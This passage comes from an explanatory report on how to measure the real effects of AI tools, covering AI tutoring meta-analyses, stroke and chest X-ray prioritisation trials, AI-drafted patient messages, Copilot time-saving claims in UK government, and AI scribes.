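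After adjusting for this bias, Bartoš and colleagues estimate an average effect of 0.196 SD, about a third of the unadjusted figure, with a plausible range from zero to 0.323. Their prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting is likely to fall, runs from −1.5 to +1.9 SD, or from large harm to large benefit. They looked for types of AI that consistently helped and types of pupil that consistently benefited, but found none. They still think it plausible that AI can help pupils learn. But a school can't use the average to predict how a particular AI tutor will affect its own pupils' learning, partly because the average combines many different products, subjects and tests.

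Many of the underlying studies also compared groups that differed in more than the AI. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies behind two prominent meta-analyses of ChatGPT. Deng and colleagues had reported an average gain of 0.70 SD, and Wang and Fan 0.87 SD. Lawson and colleagues checked whether the ChatGPT and comparison groups had similar teaching methods, equal practice for the test and equal time to learn. If one group gets feedback from ChatGPT and the other gets none, for example, any gain may come from having feedback.

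Only 6 of the 63 comparisons in the first meta-analysis, and 3 of the 46 in the second, clearly met all three conditions. Most of the others came from studies that did not describe their lessons well enough to judge, so their results are not necessarily wrong. About a third had a definite mismatch. In seven comparisons in the first meta-analysis and eight in the second, pupils in the AI group used ChatGPT during the final test. In one of these studies, students translated a text with ChatGPT while the comparison group translated it by hand, and the meta-analyses counted the difference as a benefit to learning or performance.

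The publisher retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026 because discrepancies had undermined the editors' confidence in its analysis and conclusions. Lawson and colleagues had examined 20 studies that appeared in it but not in the first meta-analysis. One was a duplicate, one had itself been retracted, one did not compare an AI group with a control group, and one was another meta-analysis. NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* reports that hundreds of later papers had cited Wang and Fan's paper by the time it was retracted. Ben Williamson, who wrote the essay, expects technology companies to supply the missing evidence with trials of their own products. Google's trial in Sierra Leone is better designed than most of the academic studies Lawson and colleagues examined, but a company chooses which products to test and how to advertise the results. Registering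 trials in advance, as Google did, at least makes it harder to hide disappointing results.

Newer reviews report smaller gains. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) combined 15 studies of generative AI in maths and found an average gain of 0.31 SD, which they call small. They plan to update the analysis regularly with new studies. For a school choosing an AI tutor, though, one good trial of a similar product with similar pupils is more useful than any of these averages.

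### Pass rates, grades and completion

Most schools will rely on figures they already collect, such as pass rates. Pass rates matter because a certificate can decide whether a pupil goes on to college or gets a job, but they count only the pupils who reach the pass mark. If the pass mark is 50 and ten pupils in a year group of 100 move from 49 marks to 50, the pass rate rises by ten percentage points and the average by a tenth of a mark. If ten others move from 15 marks to 45, the pass rate does not change. "Mastery" figures in tutoring software also count pupils who reach a threshold. De Simone and colleagues cite an American trial in which pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic when their human tutor had an AI assistant, but that figure alone does not show how much more they knew. A school should publish the average and the spread of marks alongside the pass rate.

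Grades cover more than a single test can, including essays, projects and months of steady work. They can also reveal harm. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study in which an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and lowered their grades. But grades often include work done with AI. In the Turkish school, both the practice problems and the exam counted towards pupils' final grades. If the two had equal weight, pupils with GPT Base would have averaged 34 marks and pupils with books 30, even though the GPT Base group had learned less.

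Universities have the same difficulty with coursework. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* warned in 2024 that students complete many assignments unsupervised at home, and advised universities to design such work assuming that students will use AI. Schools that want to compare grades before and after AI arrived should separate supervised from unsupervised work. If homework marks rise while marks in supervised exams stay flat, the homework marks have probably stopped measuring what pupils can do alone. Exam results also need some protection, because schools have a reason to tamper with them if their funding depends on the results.

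Completion can mean finishing an exercise or finishing a course. Finished exercises are weak evidence of learning when a chatbot can do them. FutureEd describes the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. Finishing a course is more meaningful, because students who drop out miss the remaining teaching and usually don't get the qualification.

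A higher completion rate can lower the average test score. Suppose 80 of 100 students finish an online course and average 65 marks in a supervised exam. With an AI tutor, 90 finish, and the ten who would otherwise have left average 45. The overall average falls to about 63, although no student did worse. A college that reported only the average would conclude that the tutor had failed. It can avoid this mistake by counting how many of the original 100 students reached a given mark in the exam. If that mark is 40 and every student who finished reached it, the tutor raised the number from 80 to 90.

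## Measuring how fast the service responds

The same service can look faster or unchanged depending on which times an evaluator compares, even though response time seems easier to measure than recovery or learning. To define response time, an organisation has to choose which event starts the clock, which event stops it, whose waits count, and which statistic summarises those waits.

### Where the clock starts and stops

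Stroke care shows how much the start and stop events matter. In many severe strokes, a clot blocks one of the brain's large arteries, and brain tissue keeps dying until blood flow returns. Doctors can remove the clot by thrombectomy, in which they pull it out with a device passed through an artery, usually from the groin. Only some hospitals offer this procedure, so smaller ones have to spot the blockage on a scan and transfer the patient to one that does.

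*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) studied two small hospitals in Catalonia that began using a program to look for blocked arteries. It compared 129 patients transferred before the change with 136 transferred afterwards.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Change in median wait after adjustment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival at the small hospital | Request for an ambulance transfer | 2 minutes shorter | 6 shorter to 4 longer |
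| Scan at the small hospital | Request for an ambulance transfer | 7 minutes shorter | 2 to 13 shorter |
| Arrival at the small hospital | Start of thrombectomy | 31 minutes shorter | 14 to 61 shorter |

The researchers had chosen the time from arrival to transfer request as their main outcome, so their main result is that the AI made no difference. A supplier could truthfully advertise seven minutes or 31. The time to thrombectomy matters most to patients, but something other than the program may have shortened it. Over the same period the small hospitals increased their use of CT angiography, a scan that shows the arteries, from 28 per cent of these patients to 81 per cent, so the large hospital had to repeat fewer scans. The hospitals could have made that change without AI, and the researchers had hoped that the program would reduce the need for the extra scan. Patients' disability after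 90 days was the same in both periods.

Suppliers often quote the machine's response time, such as the seconds a program takes to analyse a scan, but most of a patient's wait for a result or treatment usually has nothing to do with computing. *CT-to-CT angiography time* reports a median gap of 55 minutes between a patient's first plain scan and the angiography at smaller British stroke hospitals. A program that finds blocked arteries in two minutes can't start until the angiography is done. Machine time does matter when a person has to wait for each response. An AI tutor that takes 20 seconds to answer uses up ten minutes of a lesson with 30 exchanges.

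### Whose waits count, and how to sum them up

Waiting-time figures often include only people whose wait has ended. Suppose a clinic receives 100 referrals in the autumn and has seen 80 of those patients by the end of December. A tenth of those 80 waited more than 35 days. The other 20 are still waiting, so the equivalent figure for all 100 isn't known yet. If the clinic leaves those 20 waiting even longer, its published figure doesn't get worse. The clinic should count everyone from the date of referral and report how many are still waiting and for how long.

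The median is the wait that half of people exceed. It describes a typical experience but doesn't show how long the longest waits are, so a service should also report the 90th percentile, the wait that one in ten people exceed. A third option is the share of people seen within a time limit, as in the NHS's four-hour target for emergency departments.

The choice can make the same improvement look modest or dramatic. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, compared 222 thrombectomy patients at a Miami hospital before and after it adopted an alert program. The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell from 109 minutes to 75, or by 31 per cent. The share treated within 90 minutes, a national goal, rose from 26.5 to 68.1 per cent. The share moved so far because many of the earlier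 patients had only just missed the limit. Had the goal been 60 minutes, only about a quarter of patients would have met it even with the program. (The study had no comparison hospital, and one of its authors worked for the supplier.)

A time limit is worth reporting if something changes for the patient at that point, such as a treatment no longer being safe. Otherwise, the median and the 90th percentile together describe response times more fully.

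### Faster X-ray reports in the LungIMPACT trial

The largest randomised trial of AI prioritisation for chest X-rays shows what can happen when a tool speeds up only one stage of a long process. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff at five NHS trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. A program called qXR read every image as soon as it was taken. On randomly chosen weekdays, it also moved suspicious X-rays up the list for a radiologist or specially trained radiographer to report, while on the other days the list kept its usual order. Those reporting could see the program's markings every day, so the trial tested the effect of reordering the list, not whether AI helps people read X-rays.

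| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan, counting all later scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, counting scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the time to the report differed by more than chance could easily explain. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis was also similar.

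Patients appear to have waited longer for a CT scan, the usual next test, than for a diagnosis because the two rows describe different people. The 53-day figure covers all 13,347 patients who had any later CT scan, including those who came to an emergency department months afterwards with an unrelated problem. When the researchers checked records by hand, they found that no scan done more than 14 days after the original X-ray was done because of it. The eight-day figure is therefore much closer to what a hospital would want to know.

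The reporting times also show why a median isn't enough. Prioritisation cut the median by 27 per cent, but the fastest quarter of reports arrived within 6.6 hours instead of 15.8, while the slowest quarter took more than 93 hours instead of 99. Most of the time saved was on X-rays that were already near the front of the queue or that the program had moved there.

### Why the time saved disappeared

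A simple division gives the most that a faster stage can be expected to contribute:

share of the total wait saved = time saved at the stage ÷ total wait

Prioritisation saved about 13 hours, or about 1 per cent of the 46 days (1,104 hours) to diagnosis. Even an instant report would have saved only 47 hours, or 4 per cent. These percentages are rough because the reporting times cover all patients and the 46 days only those with cancer, but anyone could have calculated them before buying the software.

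The two-day difference in time to diagnosis is probably due to chance. The trial's interval, from 17 per cent faster to 16 per cent slower, does not rule out a gain of a week. But it is not obvious how getting a report 13 hours sooner could save a week, and the time to CT, which the trial measured far more precisely, did not change.

A small head start can become a large one for some patients without increasing the average gain. If a clinic sees new patients once a week, a report that arrives 13 hours earlier lets about one patient in 13 attend the clinic a week earlier. The other 12 gain nothing, so the average gain is still about 13 hours.

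More often the gain shrinks. Suppose a scanner handles 20 patients a day, 20 new patients are referred each day and 300 are already waiting, so each new patient waits 15 days. If every report arrives 13 hours sooner, patients join the queue sooner but are scanned on the same date, because the scanner still handles only 20 a day. Their wait for the scan grows by the 13 hours saved on the report. Something like this seems to have happened in the trial. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led it, quotes Woznitza as saying that the bottleneck is "everything that happens next", including the scan appointment, the clinic slot and the meeting of specialists.

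National guidance says that patients with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours. In the trial, 477 patients did, which is a poor result even as a share of the 2,766 scans that took place within 14 days (17 per cent). UCLH compares the 477 with the total of more than 93,000 X-rays, which exaggerates the problem because most of those X-rays gave no reason for a scan.

Members of the same team had earlier tested a different change, in which a radiographer reported the X-ray while the patient was still in the department and sent anyone with a suspicious result for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days, compared with 63 under the usual arrangement. Patients also skipped the letter, the appointment and the wait for a scan, which contributed to the saving because faster reporting alone could not account for 31 days. The study included only 49 cancers,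 so the true saving could be quite different, but it is the better guide to which steps take up the time.

Woznitza and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas, so that an AI alert triggers an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, further tests. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a large scale. Without spare scanner slots, the same-day patients would delay others. A hospital that tries this approach should track the waits of all its other CT patients as a guardrail indicator.

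A hospital can find its own bottleneck by recording the date of every step from first contact to treatment for 50 recent patients. In interviews for *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026), staff at the five trial sites said that the usefulness of prioritisation depended on the local workload. For example, reordering a list achieves little in a department that clears its list every afternoon.

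### Cancers that nobody flagged

Many hospitals start measuring response time when a test comes back abnormal, because that is when the urgent pathway begins. In LungIMPACT, this would have left out the patients who waited longest. LungIMPACT grouped the 558 patients with lung cancer by how the program and the person reporting had read the first X-ray.

| Who read the X-ray as abnormal | Patients with cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
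|---|---|---|
| Both | 450 | 38 days |
| Only the person reporting | 22 | 50 days |
| Only the AI | 53 | 106 days |
| Neither | 33 | 177 days |

Measuring the wait from an abnormal report includes the 472 patients in the top two rows and leaves out the other 86. Measuring it from an AI alert leaves out 55 patients and can also make a worse program look better. If qXR had failed to flag the 53 cancers that only it had picked up, the median wait among flagged patients would have fallen to 38 days, although no one would have been diagnosed any sooner.

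This analysis was exploratory, and the long waits don't prove that anyone made a mistake. X-rays miss about one lung cancer in five, and the researchers know of only a few clear errors by the people reporting on the X-rays. Some of the 53 patients might have been diagnosed earlier if someone had acted on the alert, but the program also raised thousands of false alarms, and the people reporting could not know which alerts were correct.

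Hospitals can include these patients by taking everyone newly diagnosed with lung cancer, looking for a chest X-ray in the year before diagnosis, and measuring the wait from the date of that X-ray, whatever its report said.

### Stroke, where minutes matter

Speed is easier to justify as a measure of benefit in stroke care, because researchers have estimated how much outcomes worsen with delay. Saver, Goyal and colleagues (2016) pooled five trials in *Time to Treatment With Endovascular Thrombectomy and Outcomes From Ischemic Stroke*. Among patients in whom doctors restored blood flow, each extra hour of delay was associated with a drop of about five percentage points in the share who could later live independently.

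The main randomised evidence on AI alerts comes from *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023). Four Houston hospitals introduced a program one after another during 2021. It analysed each scan within about five minutes, sent an alert to the stroke team's phones and let them view the images and message each other. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11 minutes (confidence interval 4 to 18). Nearly all of the reduction came after the scan. The researchers suspect that part of it came from better communication, or from staff knowing that colleagues could see how long they took.

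After 90 days, 42 per cent of patients treated with the program in place could live independently, compared with 32 per cent before. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.3, but its interval runs from 0.42 to 4.0, so the trial provides almost no evidence about the program's effect on recovery. On the pooled estimate, saving 11 minutes should help about one patient in 100. Detecting an effect of that size, a rise from 32 to 33 per cent, would take roughly 34,000 patients in each group.

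The death rate fell from 31 to 13 per cent, far more than saving 11 minutes could plausibly achieve, and Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues could not explain it. There were only four hospitals, and the teaching hospital was deliberately placed last, so the patients treated before and after may have differed in ways the comparison did not account for. The time saving is believable because it fits the way the program works, but the fall in deaths is too uncertain to use in a business case.

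Newer studies are larger but not randomised. Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, followed 970 thrombectomy patients in western Sweden from a year before the tool was introduced until two years after. The adjusted median time from scan to procedure fell from 47 minutes to 35. Most of the gain was at smaller hospitals, where the time fell from 120 minutes to 99. There was no clear overall change at the specialist hospital. The tool made one set of images available only a minute sooner, so if it caused the improvement, it probably did so by helping doctors decide. Patients' recovery did not measurably improve, but the researchers note that 970 patients were too few to detect the benefit they would expect from a time reduction of this size.

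The largest evaluation, *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, used records of 452,952 stroke patients from 2019 to 2023. At 26 hospitals that adopted the same program as part of the study, the share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3 to 4.6 per cent. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) lists this doubling among the results. But the share also rose at the other 81 hospitals, from 1.6 to 2.6 per cent. With the same proportional growth, the 26 hospitals would have reached about 3.7 per cent, so only about 0.9 points of their rise may be an effect of joining the study. The true effect could be larger, because more than two-thirds of the other hospitals had also bought stroke AI by the end of the period, or smaller, because the 26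 were not chosen at random.

NHS England also reports a 64-minute reduction in the time patients spent at a smaller hospital before leaving for a specialist one, but the evidence for this is weaker. The figure compares patients whose scans went through the software (128 minutes) with patients at the same hospitals whose scans did not (192 minutes). Some doctors may have had to send scans to the software by hand. A doctor who already suspects a blocked artery is more likely to do that and to call the ambulance quickly. Patients in the AI group did have more severe strokes, and had been in better health beforehand. They were slightly more likely to be independent when they left hospital (47.1 per cent against 45.6) and equally likely to die there. Too few had a recorded check-up at six months to show whether the difference lasted. Several of the study's researchers work for the software's maker.

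A rising treatment rate also complicates any measure of speed, because time to thrombectomy is recorded only for people who have one. Suppose a hospital treats ten patients after 90 minutes each. AI then helps it find five difficult cases it would have missed, and it treats them after 150 minutes each. The average wait rises from 90 minutes to 110, though nobody is worse off and five more people have been treated. Stroke services should therefore publish the number of eligible patients they treated alongside their treatment times.

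### AI-drafted replies to patients' messages

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through online portals. AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery* cites an American analysis in which messages per patient rose from about one a year in 2020 to 2.5 in 2025. Many health systems now have a language model draft a reply for the clinician to edit and send. At least three times matter here: the patient's wait for an answer, the clinician's reading time and the clinician's writing time. Studies tend to measure the clinician's time rather than the patient's wait.

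Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), examines how closely drafts match what clinicians would write. According to Patient Care Online (2026), the release gave no response times or direct measurements of clinicians' time, despite its headline. How much a draft needs changing is a reasonable sign of its quality but not a reliable measure of editing time, because a doctor can delete a bad paragraph in a second or spend a minute checking one wrong dose.

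*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed computer logs from 75 staff at a New York health system. The staff used 19.4 per cent of the drafts, and "turnaround time" fell by 6.76 per cent. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds a message. If 20 seconds is about 7 per cent, the full turnaround was about five minutes. The figure must therefore describe how long staff spent dealing with a message, since patients can hardly have waited only five minutes for an answer.

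The system also wrote drafts for the 80 per cent of messages that received no reply, such as simple thank-yous. If a clinician saves 20 seconds on each of 20 messages but spends five seconds glancing at each of 80 unneeded drafts, she saves no time overall.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) timed the stages separately for 919 messages at a Dutch teaching hospital. Clinicians could start with the draft or a blank page.

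| Median | Blank page | Draft, at least 10% kept | Draft, less than 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Writing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 153 seconds | 171 seconds |
| Length of reply | 34 words | 54 words | 37 words |

An evaluation that timed only the writing would have found that useful drafts saved 14 seconds. But clinicians spent longer reading before they wrote, and the total time hardly changed. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in each column may differ in difficulty. The researchers also excluded the slowest messages as probable interruptions, which is sensible for measuring effort but would be wrong for measuring how long patients wait.

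Replies that made real use of the draft were about 60 per cent longer. The study did not measure whether patients wanted longer replies, so writing more words per minute is not necessarily a benefit. An earlier study of 122 doctors in San Diego, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, also found longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Feeling less burdened may be a real benefit, and surveying clinicians would measure it better than timing their replies.

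None of these savings would shorten the patient's wait by much. If a doctor answers messages at six each evening, a patient who writes at nine in the morning waits nine hours. Saving 20 seconds on each of ten messages brings the last reply forward by about three minutes. A clinic that wants quicker answers would probably gain more from a second session at midday. To find out, it should measure the time from when a patient sends a message to when a reply settles the question, leaving out messages that need no answer.

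### Feedback and marking in schools

AI can mark a pupil's work in seconds, while a teacher might take a week. Unlike in stroke care, though, faster is not reliably better in education. *Timing of Feedback and Verbal Learning* (Kulik and Kulik, 1988) found that immediate feedback usually worked better in studies of real classroom quizzes, while delayed feedback often worked better in laboratory experiments on memorising answers. *ManyClasses 1* (Fyfe, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2021) compared immediate feedback with feedback a few days later across 38 college classes and found almost no average difference in later test results.

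Immediate feedback should help most when a pupil would otherwise go on practising a mistake. A beginner who gets the sign wrong whenever she moves a term across an equation can make the same error in 20 homework problems before her teacher sees any of them. If she is corrected after the first problem, she can practise the right method on the other 19, and she still remembers what she was thinking when she made the mistake. Feedback that arrives two weeks later often goes unread because the class has moved on.

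Delayed feedback can help a pupil who understands the method but needs to remember it, because returning to a problem after some forgetting works as a second round of study. In *Delaying Feedback Promotes Transfer of Knowledge Despite Student Preferences to Receive Feedback Immediately* (2014), Mullet, Butler and colleagues gave engineering students feedback on homework either straight after the deadline or a week later. The students did better on new exam problems when the feedback came late, although they thought prompt feedback had helped them more. A school that judged marking speed by pupils' satisfaction would therefore have chosen the less effective timing.

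Feedback on a finished attempt is also different from help given before the pupil has made one. In the Turkish experiment, pupils who could get answers from GPT Base while practising later did worse in the exam. Measuring response time would make that chatbot look good, even though a faster answer leaves the pupil less time to work it out. A school using a tutor of this kind should record whether pupils make a serious attempt before they receive help, and should not set a target for how quickly the help comes.

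Response time for marking is best measured from when a pupil hands in work to when she has used the comments to correct it. If the software returns essays in a minute but the class has no time to revise them until next Thursday, the faster marking changes little, as with the X-ray reports. The teacher would have to move the revision lesson earlier to get the benefit. Fast marking has no value if the marks are wrong, so a teacher should re-mark a random sample without seeing the software's grades.

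Schools can test how the timing of feedback affects learning, since most marking software can delay its feedback. A maths department could randomly assign half its topics to instant feedback and half to next-day feedback, then compare pupils' unaided scores on the two sets a month later. The result would be imprecise with only a handful of topics, so it would be better for several schools to pool their results.

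## Measuring staff time and labour cost

Software that marks essays in a minute may do more for the teacher's evening than for the pupil's wait. Managers often count saved time as money, but getting from minutes to money takes four steps. They have to measure the time, subtract new work such as checking and correcting, find out what staff do with the time that is left, and put a price on it:

saving = hours freed × share put to valued use × hourly cost − (licence + training + review)

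The hourly cost is pay plus pension contributions and payroll taxes. A valued use of the freed time might be seeing another patient, preparing a better lesson or going home on time, and the organisation should decide which uses count before it sees any results. If staff have already subtracted their own checking from the hours freed, the review cost should cover only extra work, such as a colleague's monthly audit of AI-written notes, so that checking isn't counted twice.

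A cash-releasing saving lowers spending. A hospital that stops buying 100 hours of agency typing a month at £20 an hour has £2,000 more to spend each month. If 120 salaried secretaries each save 50 minutes a month, they also save 100 hours, but the payroll stays the same. The secretaries may do something useful with the time, and the hospital can reasonably put a value on it, but the hospital has no extra money to spend.

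### The NHS's 43 minutes a day

In October 2025 the UK government's *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* announced that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, could save NHS staff an average of 43 minutes per person per day. The pilot involved more than 30,000 staff in 90 organisations. NHS England repeated the figure in June 2026 in *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*, which announced access for 505,000 people.

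The 43 minutes came from participants' own estimates, as Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) noted, and not from timing their work. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* reported that the method was still unpublished when the roll-out was announced. A freedom of information request has since produced a document that reveals part of it. According to Office Watch's *Copilot Saves "43 Minutes a Day"?*, which relies on a story in the magazine *Private Eye*, the figure came from 86 case studies nominated by the participating organisations, though another part of the document puts the number at 69. The document also gives savings of 33 minutes a day and of four hours a month. It was written by Accenture, a consultancy that sells Copilot projects to the government.

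Nominated success stories can show what a tool does for people who get on well with it, but not its average effect across 30,000 staff, most of whom were not asked.

The government's announcement also implies a much lower figure. It says that a full roll-out could save 400,000 hours a month, and it bases its estimate of the money saved on 100,000 users. If both numbers describe the same roll-out, each user saves four hours a month, or about 12 minutes a working day. Part of the 400,000 hours seems to come from multiplying an assumed saving per meeting by the number of meetings. The announcement gives 83,333 hours saved on meeting notes and says that the NHS holds over a million Teams meetings a month, and 83,333 hours is exactly five minutes for each of a million meetings. The 271,000 hours saved on email would require saving about 95 seconds on every one of the 10.3 million emails that staff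 send each month, including very short ones.

Even the conversion to "5 weeks of time per person annually" is generous, because 43 minutes a day adds up to five 37.5-hour weeks only for someone who works 260 days a year and takes no holiday.

### Other government trials of Copilot

Several UK government departments have tested the same product and published more detail about their methods. The largest trial, described in the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. The reported average saving of 26 minutes a day was also the users' own estimate, with no comparison group.

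In *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) compared 1,716 staff who had a Copilot licence with 2,535 who did not. It surveyed both groups on how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, and adjusted for differences such as grade, age and type of job. Its main estimate was a saving of 19 minutes a day.

This number is the average across the eight tasks, not the total for the day. The savings range from 9 minutes on summarising meetings to 26 on searching for information. Together they come to 155 minutes, which is hard to believe when only 30 per cent of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. Survey answers about time are probably too rough to add up this way. The department recorded them in bands, such as 15 to 30 minutes, and used the bottom of each band.

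The estimate also depends on whether the analysts adjusted for people's interest in AI. It was 10 to 12 minutes per task before that adjustment and 19 minutes after it. DWP suggests that keen users tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, so a simple comparison hides part of the benefit. That is possible, but the survey asked about interest in AI after people had been using Copilot for months. If using it had made them keener, the adjustment could distort the result. It is safer to report a range of 10 to 19 minutes per task, and to note that most of the staff had volunteered or been put forward by colleagues.

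HMRC, the tax authority, went further and allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random. Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports a saving of about 60 minutes a week for a full-time worker, after HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for the kind of people who answer surveys. Office Watch calls this "carefully measured", but the estimate also started from what people said they had saved. Random allocation doesn't make people better at guessing how long an email would have taken without help.

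### Subtracting the new work

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) is the most useful of these evaluations for anyone planning their own, because it subtracted the time spent on work that Copilot created from the time it saved. For one week, 300 licence holders kept a diary of each task they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. They also recorded whether they had used the output, and whether they had done the task only because they had Copilot. If they hadn't used the output, or wouldn't otherwise have done the task, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss.

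| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | After deducting unused outputs | After also deducting extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

Weighting each kind of task by how often it appeared in the diaries gives a rough daily total. The reported savings come to about 55 minutes a day per person, which falls to about 25 after the deductions. More than half of the apparent saving was therefore time credited to work that nobody used or that nobody would otherwise have done.

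Counting every extra task as a loss is probably too harsh. Getting a written summary of a meeting that no one would otherwise have minuted takes time, but the summary may be worth having. An evaluator could ask which extra tasks people would still do if they had to do them by hand, and count those as valued.

The department also had an observer time six staff with Copilot and five without as they did set tasks. An analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, against almost 42 for non-users, and scored better for accuracy. They made slides nearly eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for non-users. In Excel they were slower (25 minutes against just over 20) and less accurate. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results. But staff had recorded data analysis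 in their diaries as one of the biggest time-savers, and the observed sessions suggest they may have been wrong. Observation is expensive, but a few hours of it can show which self-reports to distrust.

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. It had collected little data on productivity, so this is weak evidence either way.

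| Trial | Comparison group | How staff time was estimated | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS pilot | None | Users' estimates in nominated case studies | 43 minutes a day |
| Twelve government organisations | None | Users' estimates | 26 minutes a day |
| DWP | Non-users, not randomised | Time spent on tasks, from surveys | 10 to 19 minutes a day, averaged over eight tasks |
| Department for Business and Trade | A handful of non-users | Diaries with deductions, some observation | About 25 minutes a day, from the rough calculation above |
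| HMRC | Randomised | Users' estimates, adjusted | About 12 minutes a day |

The trials covered different jobs, so method alone does not explain why their results differ. But a manager with no data of her own should plan on a figure closer to 12 minutes than to 43.

The lower figure could still justify the purchase. Office Watch puts the NHS deal at around £120 million, or about £240 for each of the 505,000 staff. If an hour of staff time costs £20, each person must put 12 saved hours to good use over the life of the deal to cover its cost. At an hour a week, staff would save that much in about three months. The purchase can therefore be justified without a saving of 43 minutes, but only if staff use the program and do something worthwhile with the time they save. In the Department for Business and Trade, about 30 per cent of licence holders used Copilot on a typical working day.

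How staff use the saved time is harder to establish. Of the DWP users who reported saving time, 89 per cent said they spent it on other work, and some said they finally got to important projects that were never urgent. Others took breaks they used to skip. Few organisations check whether the other work was worth more than the work it replaced.

### AI scribes and software logs

Software logs measure staff time without guesswork, because a medical record system stores when each clinician opens, types in and closes a patient's record. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) used such logs in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* to study AI note-takers, also called scribes. They followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. They used a difference-in-differences comparison with intention-to-treat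 analysis.

| Measure | Change with a scribe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All time in the record, per 8 hours of scheduled patient care | 13.4 minutes less | 9.1 to 17.7 less |
| Time on notes, per 8 scheduled hours | 16.0 minutes less | 13.7 to 18.3 less |
| Record work outside scheduled hours, per 8 scheduled hours | 3.1 minutes less | 6.8 less to 0.5 more |
| Visits per week | 0.49 more | 0.17 to 0.81 more |
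| Revenue from visits per month | $167 more | $87 to $248 more |

Time on notes fell by about 10 per cent and total time in the record by 3 per cent. The total fell by less apparently because clinicians spent a few of the saved minutes elsewhere in the record, perhaps reading old notes or answering messages. A hospital that measured only note-writing would have overstated the saving.

These savings are smaller than some reported by single hospitals. Rotenstein and colleagues cite one health system where using scribes was associated with 20 per cent less time on notes per appointment and 30 per cent less after-hours work. Publication bias may explain part of the gap, so the pooled figures are a better guide for buyers.

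Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits spent 27 fewer minutes on notes and saw about one more patient a week. Only 32 per cent of those with access were known to use it that much. These heavy users may differ from other clinicians, just as pupils who log in to a tutor may differ from those who don't.

Logs record that a clinician had a note open, but not whether she was correcting a wrong dose or on the phone. They also leave out work done away from the screen. Clinicians at four of the five systems had chosen to have a scribe, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one, although the two groups' trends before adoption were mostly similar.

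### From 13.4 minutes to dollars

For a clinician with 30 hours of scheduled patient care a week, saving 13.4 minutes per 8 hours frees 13.4 × 30 ÷ 8, or about 50 minutes a week. That is 3.6 hours over an average month of 4.33 weeks. At an assumed cost of $150 an hour, the estimated value of the time saved is about $544 a month. The observed gain in revenue was $167.

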